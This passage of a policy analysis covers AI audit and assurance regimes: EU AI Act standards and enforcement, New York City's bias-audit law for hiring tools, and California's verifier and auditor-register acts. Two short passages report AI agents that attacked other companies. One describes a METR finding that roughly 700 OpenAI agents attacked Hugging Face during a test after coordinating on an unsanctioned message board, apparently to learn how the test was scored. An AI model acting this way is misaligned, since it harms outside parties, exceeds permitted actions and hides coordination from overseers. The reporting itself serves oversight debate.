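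Several others have reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment on a draft:

- The enquiry on cybersecurity opened on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date.
- The enquiry on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, opened on 28 May, according to CEN's *prEN 18229-1*.
- The German enquiry on risk management ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN (2026), Germany's standards body. The drafters had already sent a version to the Commission in December 2025, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, reports.

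In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on a draft goes well, they will skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition. This saves months, but the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

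The process is also hard for outsiders to follow because the committee that writes the standards shares its minutes and attendance lists only with participants. In an inquiry, the European Ombudsman questioned the Commission about this secrecy and asked whether it would write its own specifications if the standards were deficient. The secrecy matters because, if experts from AI companies set an easy test for bias, a company could pass it and be presumed to comply with the law.

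### National authorities

Each member state must name at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority designates and supervises notified bodies, while a market surveillance authority checks products on sale and can punish companies that break the rules. Countries can give these jobs to existing regulators, and the Act often expects them to. For example, financial supervisors normally oversee the AI that banks use in their regulated business, and product safety authorities oversee AI in the products they already inspect. Ireland has named about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). This arrangement resembles Britain's sector-based approach, except that all 15 enforce the same Act.

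An applicant who suspects the hiring tool discriminates can complain to the market surveillance authority. National equality bodies can also obtain the documents that companies must keep under the Act, but since the Omnibus they have to request them through the authority, which must respond without undue delay.

Many countries weren't ready by 2 August 2025, the deadline for naming their authorities. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In July the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission can take a country to court for failing to name its authorities (European Commission, *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*).

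A country without a notifying authority cannot designate notified bodies. Authorities also had no agreed way to record what each body was competent to assess until the Omnibus added a list of codes for different types of AI. Very few bodies can have completed designation under the Act before the codes were added. The Commission planned guidelines on designating notified bodies, according to a document published by IPEX, an information exchange between European parliaments.

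### What happened with medical devices

The EU has already required outside assessments of medical devices before there were enough assessors. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system without noticing. The EU responded with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required stronger evidence from manufacturers and more competence from notified bodies. Existing bodies had to apply for designation again. The regulation also moved much medical software into classes that need an outside assessment.

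When the regulation took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had been designated. By October 2022, according to Commission figures, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Manufacturers still held nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules, most of which would expire by May 2024. The Commission expected notified bodies to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

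Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so in March 2023 the EU postponed its deadline for manufacturers to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. Many manufacturers had contributed to the problem by putting off their applications, but the EU had also made the notified bodies' job harder while adding to their work.

When notified bodies are scarce, those with long queues have less reason to be lenient, because they can replace clients who leave. But they can also turn work away, and small companies with unusual products may struggle to find anyone to assess them.

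Makers of medical AI will depend on the same notified bodies, which will have to learn a second set of rules. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. The Omnibus is meant to prevent another bottleneck. Bodies that already assess medical devices and certain other products can also assess the AI in them, if their existing designation covered specified points on independence and competence. They can apply for both designations at once where the product's own rules allow it. They must apply under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the duties for these products begin on 2 August 2028. A body that applied on the last day would have about six months to complete a process that often took years for medical devices.

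### The case for and against delay

The high-risk duties for hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another delay.

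The European Union justifies the postponement by saying that delays in establishing standards, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements together made compliance more expensive than expected. This argument is strong for medical devices and biometric systems, because a manufacturer that needs a certificate has no alternative if no notified body can issue one. The medical device backlog shows how serious this problem can become.

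The case for delay is weaker for hiring tools, since their vendors don't need a notified body. The vendors could have written a technical file and tested for bias without harmonised standards, though they would have been less sure of satisfying the authorities. The EU could have started these duties on time and been lenient with fines in the first year.

The delay also has a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. The provider can keep selling the same version to new customers. A vendor that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the assessment for years, and would have a reason not to redesign a flawed product. The exemption ends sooner for systems intended for public authorities, which providers must make comply by August 2030.

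The Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties, but it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, only nine days before they would have started. Companies that had prepared for the original deadline gained little. Next time, a company that paid for an early audit might reasonably wait, and an assurance firm might reasonably delay hiring staff to meet the demand that the law is supposed to create.

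The Omnibus reduced the demand for assessment in two ways besides the delay. It moved machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into separate rules, which the Commission must write in time for them to apply by August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. These changes save companies work, some of which probably had little value. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These could affect demand as much as the changes to the law.

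### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, such as keeping technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

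On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules that Britain's AI Security Institute does not have. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules do not require a developer to hire an outside auditor, but developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find anyone qualified. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. A company that does not sign must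 show in some other way that it complies.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office but cannot order developers to do anything. If the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the office a formal alert, and the office can respond by demanding information or evaluating the model. The office can appoint panel experts to carry out an evaluation. Because expertise is scarce, it makes sense that national authorities can ask the panel for help too, though they may have to pay its fees.

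The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a French authority would supervise a similar tool that a small French vendor built on the same model. For the systems it supervises, the office can inspect business premises, appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Exceptions include regulated products and some financial services.

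The office is small for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, according to an earlier parliamentary reply, the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds. Britain has more people to test models, with more than 100 technical specialists at its institute, but less power than the EU to require testing.

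The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have only 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was facing criticism in early October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

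Fining American companies also carries a political risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

The AI Office has started to use its powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

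*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act may not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The office could argue that a developer's duty to assess serious risks begins before release. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules on unreleased models have the same gap that the British business committee found in the UK's rules.

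## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for racial and sex bias within the past year. The EU, by contrast, will let vendors of hiring tools assess their own products. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. New York was the first government to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, so it has the longest record of how such a requirement works in practice. Few employers have published audits, and the city has done little to find out why.

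### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

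Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as on what the tool does. An employer that interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores needs an audit, but another employer renting the same software does not if it tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than the applicant's CV.

An auditor does not count as independent if it was involved in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, it cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The rules do not treat the audit fee as such an interest, so auditors can still depend on the companies they audit for work, as auditors did in Gujarat.

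The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the date, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before it uses the tool. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. As Wright and colleagues explain in *Null Compliance* (2024), the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500.

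### The impact ratio

Auditors measure bias with the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The table uses figures for four of the seven racial and ethnic groups in the department's example of a CV-screening tool.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
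|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women and for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

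American employers usually compare the ratio with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal guidance on discrimination, a ratio below that generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The Black applicants' ratio of 0.84 is just above the threshold.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools. The department's second example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", with an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that got this result could publish it, notify candidates and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but someone would have to invoke them.

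The council hoped that publishing audit results would make a pass mark unnecessary, because applicants could avoid biased employers and employers could demand better tools. That depends on people finding the audits and on the audits being informative.

### What the ratio can miss

A large advantage of the ratio is that an auditor can calculate it from hiring records without seeing inside the model. If a tool favoured certain neighbourhoods and so rejected more Black applicants, the ratio could reveal the disparity even if nobody knew the cause. But the ratio can also look good when a tool treats people badly.

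The department's example leaves out 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If all of them were Black and had been rejected, the Black selection rate would fall to 170 out of 640, and the impact ratio to 0.51. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did similar calculations for the 116 audits they could find, which employers and vendors had published by November 2024. Of these audits, 83% were missing some demographic data. Under the same extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%.

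Employers can share an audit that combines records from several companies and jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 30 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, a ratio of 0.5, and 60 Black and 30 white applicants for the second. The pooled ratio is 1.0, although the tool disadvantaged one group in each job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

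For scoring tools, the ratio compares how often each group scores above the median. That can be the wrong cut-off, because an employer may interview only the top tenth. A tool could put equal shares of men and women in the upper half and still give nearly all the highest scores to men.

**Test data.** An auditor can use artificial data if there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports were based on artificial data, including some based on randomly generated scores, which don't show how the tool treats real applicants.

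The required calculations also don't cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical reason for this exception is that a single selection can greatly change a small group's ratio. In the department's CV-screening example, the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But the exception often removes Indigenous applicants from the results altogether.

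### The search for audits at 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes in them.

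The students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff, for example.

The roughly 95% of these employers with no visible audit did not necessarily break the law. They might not use an automated tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, or might have posted the audit somewhere obscure. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers can send notices by mail or email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can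 count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers' replies suggest that many had decided the law did not cover them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said it did not apply. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. The law may have worked in that last case, though nobody knows whether the employer's human recruiters are any fairer than the tools were.

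Suspiciously few of the impact ratios in these audits, nine of 386, were below 0.8. Employers had a clear reason to withhold low ratios, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use them as evidence. Not publishing risked only a city fine, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

Gerchick and colleagues found less favourable results in their larger collection, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one places it in the 53%. Some employers evidently publish unfavourable results. But neither study can show how biased hiring tools in New York are overall, because neither includes the audits that employers did not publish.

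### What auditors told researchers

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts involved with the law. Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. This testimony comes from a small group, but it supports the suspicion that the public audits are skewed towards favourable results.

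Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. Vendors often hold the records, but the law places its duties on employers, partly because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Some vendors feared exposing trade secrets, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made data harder to get. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what they needed.

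Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and thought this meant their tools could not be biased. Auditors said that people in the field still guessed race or sex from names, although the city's rules do not allow it. One client without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are.

The rules also give little guidance on how to choose the records for an audit. An auditor told the researchers that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) similarly criticize the rules for leaving auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

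Interviewees disagreed about who counts as an auditor. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on how to improve, while others thought this would destroy the auditor's independence. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's company, despite the rule against auditors who work for the employer. Requiring auditors to be accredited or licensed might settle such disputes, but New York does not do so. California is trying a registry of auditors.

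The definition of a covered tool caused the most trouble. Vendors had lobbied for a narrow definition, and civil society groups had warned that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. It did create business for auditors, some of whom said audits had led clients to examine their use of AI more widely. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", meaning a flawed first attempt that has to come before better ones.

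### The Comptroller's audit

On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

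The 17 cases were only potential violations, because nobody had fully investigated them. The Comptroller's sample came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it covered only employers that had published something. The review could not show how many employers that had published nothing had broken the law.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

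The department reviewed the 32 companies without using its enforcement workbook for assessing cases or consulting the city's technology office, although it could have done both. In June 2025, about five months before the Comptroller's report, the department's commissioner told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". The commissioner also said that the previous administration had given the department no new resources for the job, and described its approach as "education-first" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

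In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, technical help from the city's technology office, and closer reviews that could include demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the cases the Comptroller identified.

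### Why so few complaints arrived

The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants normally learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, but an employer that decides its tool is outside the law sends no notice, so its applicants don't know there is anything to complain about. Without a complaint, the department does not check the employer's decision. An employer can therefore avoid scrutiny whether it misread the law or deliberately evaded it.

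The department could have broken this circle by looking for violations itself. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller found it could. In its reply, the department blamed a lack of resources, which suggests that the main obstacle was practical. Looking for violations would still have required people who could question an employer's account of how it uses a tool and recognise a poor audit.

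Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, so that employers no longer decide whether the law applies to them. They also want employers to file audits in one public place. Together, these changes would make it much easier to recognise a missing audit as a breach, though someone would still have to find out which employers use the tools. Groves and colleagues suggest extending audit duties to vendors, which know who their customers are.

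Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. That would give the audits consequences, but it would also give employers and auditors a stronger reason to choose data that produces a ratio just above the minimum. Auditors in Gujarat did much the same when they reported pollution just below the legal limit. A minimum ratio would therefore need repeat checks by someone the employer does not pay.

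### What has changed since

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division is helping it pursue complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

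It is less clear that the more aggressive approach WilmerHale describes has led to action under Local Law 144. That approach has centred on consumer protection, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

The New York City Council has also returned to the subject with *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Another bill, reported by Hoodline in May, would create an office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. In October, the whole council held a hearing on a series of AI bills, according to EPIC, a privacy group that testified there. A better complaints office would help applicants who know that a tool assessed them, but many will not know unless the city also checks employers that send no notices.

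## California's law on state-approved AI verifiers

On 9 September 2026, as CIO Dive reported, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts under which California will approve and register AI auditors. Neither act requires any company to hire one. New York, by contrast, requires audits of hiring tools but does not approve the auditors.

The first act, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The second, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, will run both schemes.

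### How an organisation becomes an IVO

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the approval criteria and the procedures for withdrawing approval, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The act sets no deadline for approving verifiers, although Stan reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) that the state must certify them by that date.

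An applicant can be a company, a non-profit or a university. It must show that it is qualified and describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. Earlier drafts, but not the final act, also required a plan for reducing the risks of AI, which the IVO would have had to carry out.

The act defines an audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, another California law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and an auditor could check whether a developer does so. The act doesn't list any tests that an IVO must run. An earlier version would have had auditors assess whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the new definition, an audit doesn't have to show whether a particular hiring tool is fair,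 and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

An IVO may test the tool anyway, since the agency approves it for its skill in assessing risks. But the act is unclear about what IVOs are for. It defines them as a kind of auditor that checks compliance with state law, but says they don't have to conduct such audits to register.

**Independence.** The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest, avoids any operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses, and reaches its own conclusions. A company may pay its IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The rule does not stop a dissatisfied company from hiring a different IVO the next year, which is the kind of pressure that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits.

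The agency's procedures for withdrawing an IVO's approval must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. An early draft limited each approval to three years, but the final act sets no time limit. Unless the agency adds one, an IVO keeps its approval until there is a reason to withdraw it.

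Starting no sooner than a year after its approval, each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding or governance that affect its independence. The report does not have to name the companies the IVO assessed or include its findings.

### What the register adds

Auditors do not need IVO approval, but they must register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state law without registering, according to the text of the act in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit against, which standards they use and what accreditation they hold, and the agency will publish this information. The act does not require a test of competence before an auditor registers.

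Registered auditors must follow rules of conduct, which include these:

- They may not audit their own work, or a client in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- An individual may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
- A firm may not assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
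- The audit report must state what the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the information or access they had.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for 10 years and may not punish employees who report breaches.

The rule about gaps is good because it would stop an auditor who saw only policy documents from implying that they had examined the system. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and neither act requires anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

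An earlier version of the act barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final act lets them apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. If it finds a breach, it can refer the case to the state's Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the rules, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints about them.

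New York's experience suggests that a complaint-based system will miss a lot. In California, the client may be happy with a lenient audit, and the people it harms may never see the report. The auditor's own staff are therefore the most likely source of complaints, so the act's whistleblower protection may be its most useful part.

The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The act lets it charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors registered and split a $5 million bill, each would pay $50,000 a year, which could deter a small firm that only tests hiring tools. SB 813 has the opposite problem because it provides no money for approving IVOs, and legislators removed an earlier provision for charging them fees.

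### From "regulatory markets" to SB 813

The idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI comes from academic work on "regulatory markets". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed it in 2019. In their design, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every company in the market must choose one and pay it. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcome. The government checks their results and takes away the licences of those that fail.

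Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, campaigned for a version of this. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that the public doubts whether government or industry can create and enforce good rules. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom as the bill's source.

SB 813 was originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, but legislators replaced its text with a proposal on AI. The AI version then changed considerably, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. At first, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. Each body would have needed a plan to address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models that act on their own or escape.

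The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to try again the next year, in California and elsewhere, and to change the legal protection companies would get for taking part. A January 2026 draft proposed a new state commission on AI standards and safety. In June, Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, agreed to make their bills work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

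The draft that the California Assembly analysed in mid-2026 still had the commission. It also allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard", separate from audits of compliance with the law. The final version, which the Senate approved by 37 votes to none on 30 August, had neither. Agreement may have been easy because the bill by then required little of anyone.

### The legal protection that disappeared

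Fathom's scheme was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to join. The first AI version of SB 813 offered them strong legal protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have an affirmative defence, meaning it could escape liability by proving that the model had a valid certificate at the time.

The next version was milder, creating a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win, but would have to prove that the developer had been careless, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's files. The January 2026 draft dropped the presumption too.

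The objection to both versions is that a developer would have chosen and paid the body whose certificate protected it in court. This could reward bad audits. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of facing a $50 million injury claim, an expected loss of $1 million. If a certificate provided a complete defence, it would be worth up to $1 million to the developer, even if the audit was shallow and the model was no safer. The defence would have removed the advantage that liability normally has over other ways of raising demand for assurance. CDT, a Washington digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

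Fathom's position has some merit, because a developer that pays for a thorough check and acts on the findings has been more careful than one that does neither, and a court should take that into account. Digital Watch's event summary, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, records that Fathom still favoured a rebuttable presumption, along with easier access to insurance and an advantage over unverified competitors. Insurers may ask for verification regardless of the law, but they have little reason to trust it if verifiers compete by being lenient.

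Under the final act, an audit that followed one of the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A jury can count the audit in a careful developer's favor, or ignore it if it was worthless. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The act refers to an audit that someone has performed, without specifying that the company passed it, so an injured person might also try to use a critical audit against the developer. Some developers may avoid audits for that reason.

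I think the compromise on liability is sensible, but it leaves the scheme with weak demand.

Hadfield and Clark's approach creates demand by requiring companies to buy assurance, and Fathom's does so by offering them legal protection. California has adopted neither, so like Britain it is improving the supply of assurance and hoping that companies will buy it.

### Should verifiers compete?

The main arguments for private verifiers are speed and expertise. AI developers release new models every few months, and a verifier can change its tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. It can also usually pay specialists more than a state agency can. Having several verifiers also helps, because nobody yet knows the best way to test these systems. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure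 what assessors want to know.

Verifiers who compete for customers can compete on leniency as well as on quality. Even some likely customers worry about this. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic has called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment, but SB 813 has no such fund.

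Supporters reply that a verifier's reputation will keep it honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of Enron, a fraudulent energy company. The coalition advised legislators on these laws and supports them. But Andersen's excellent reputation did not stop it from approving the accounts. After the scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. California's agency has no comparable duty to inspect IVOs or repeat a sample of their work.

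Having several verifiers need not cause this race. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on each frontier developer to let several evaluation organisations work inside the company and publish their disagreements. A stricter evaluator could then contradict a lenient one using the same evidence. SB 813, by contrast, lets each company hire one IVO or none.

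The forum also wants evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's own, more detailed independence standard is full of loopholes. The essay's hypothetical example is an evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister and now evaluates the company with money from his father's charity. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears that he won't be invited to do the next evaluation if his report is critical.

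California's register would address some of these problems. The evaluator could not negotiate for the job until he had finished, and the family ties might well count as a relationship that impairs his independence. But no rule addresses his fear of losing future work. That fear may matter most for frontier models, because an evaluator who loses access to a handful of developers has no others to evaluate.

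The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 for a different reason. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a hearing that the register was "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. The final timetable partly addresses this, since the agency must identify standards for IVOs a year before registration becomes compulsory. But the agency can only choose from existing standards, and the European Union's experience suggests that a year may not be enough to produce better ones.

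### Who paid for METR's investigation

A 2026 investigation shows how hard it is to be independent of a frontier developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated. Its August report found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

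Stan reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

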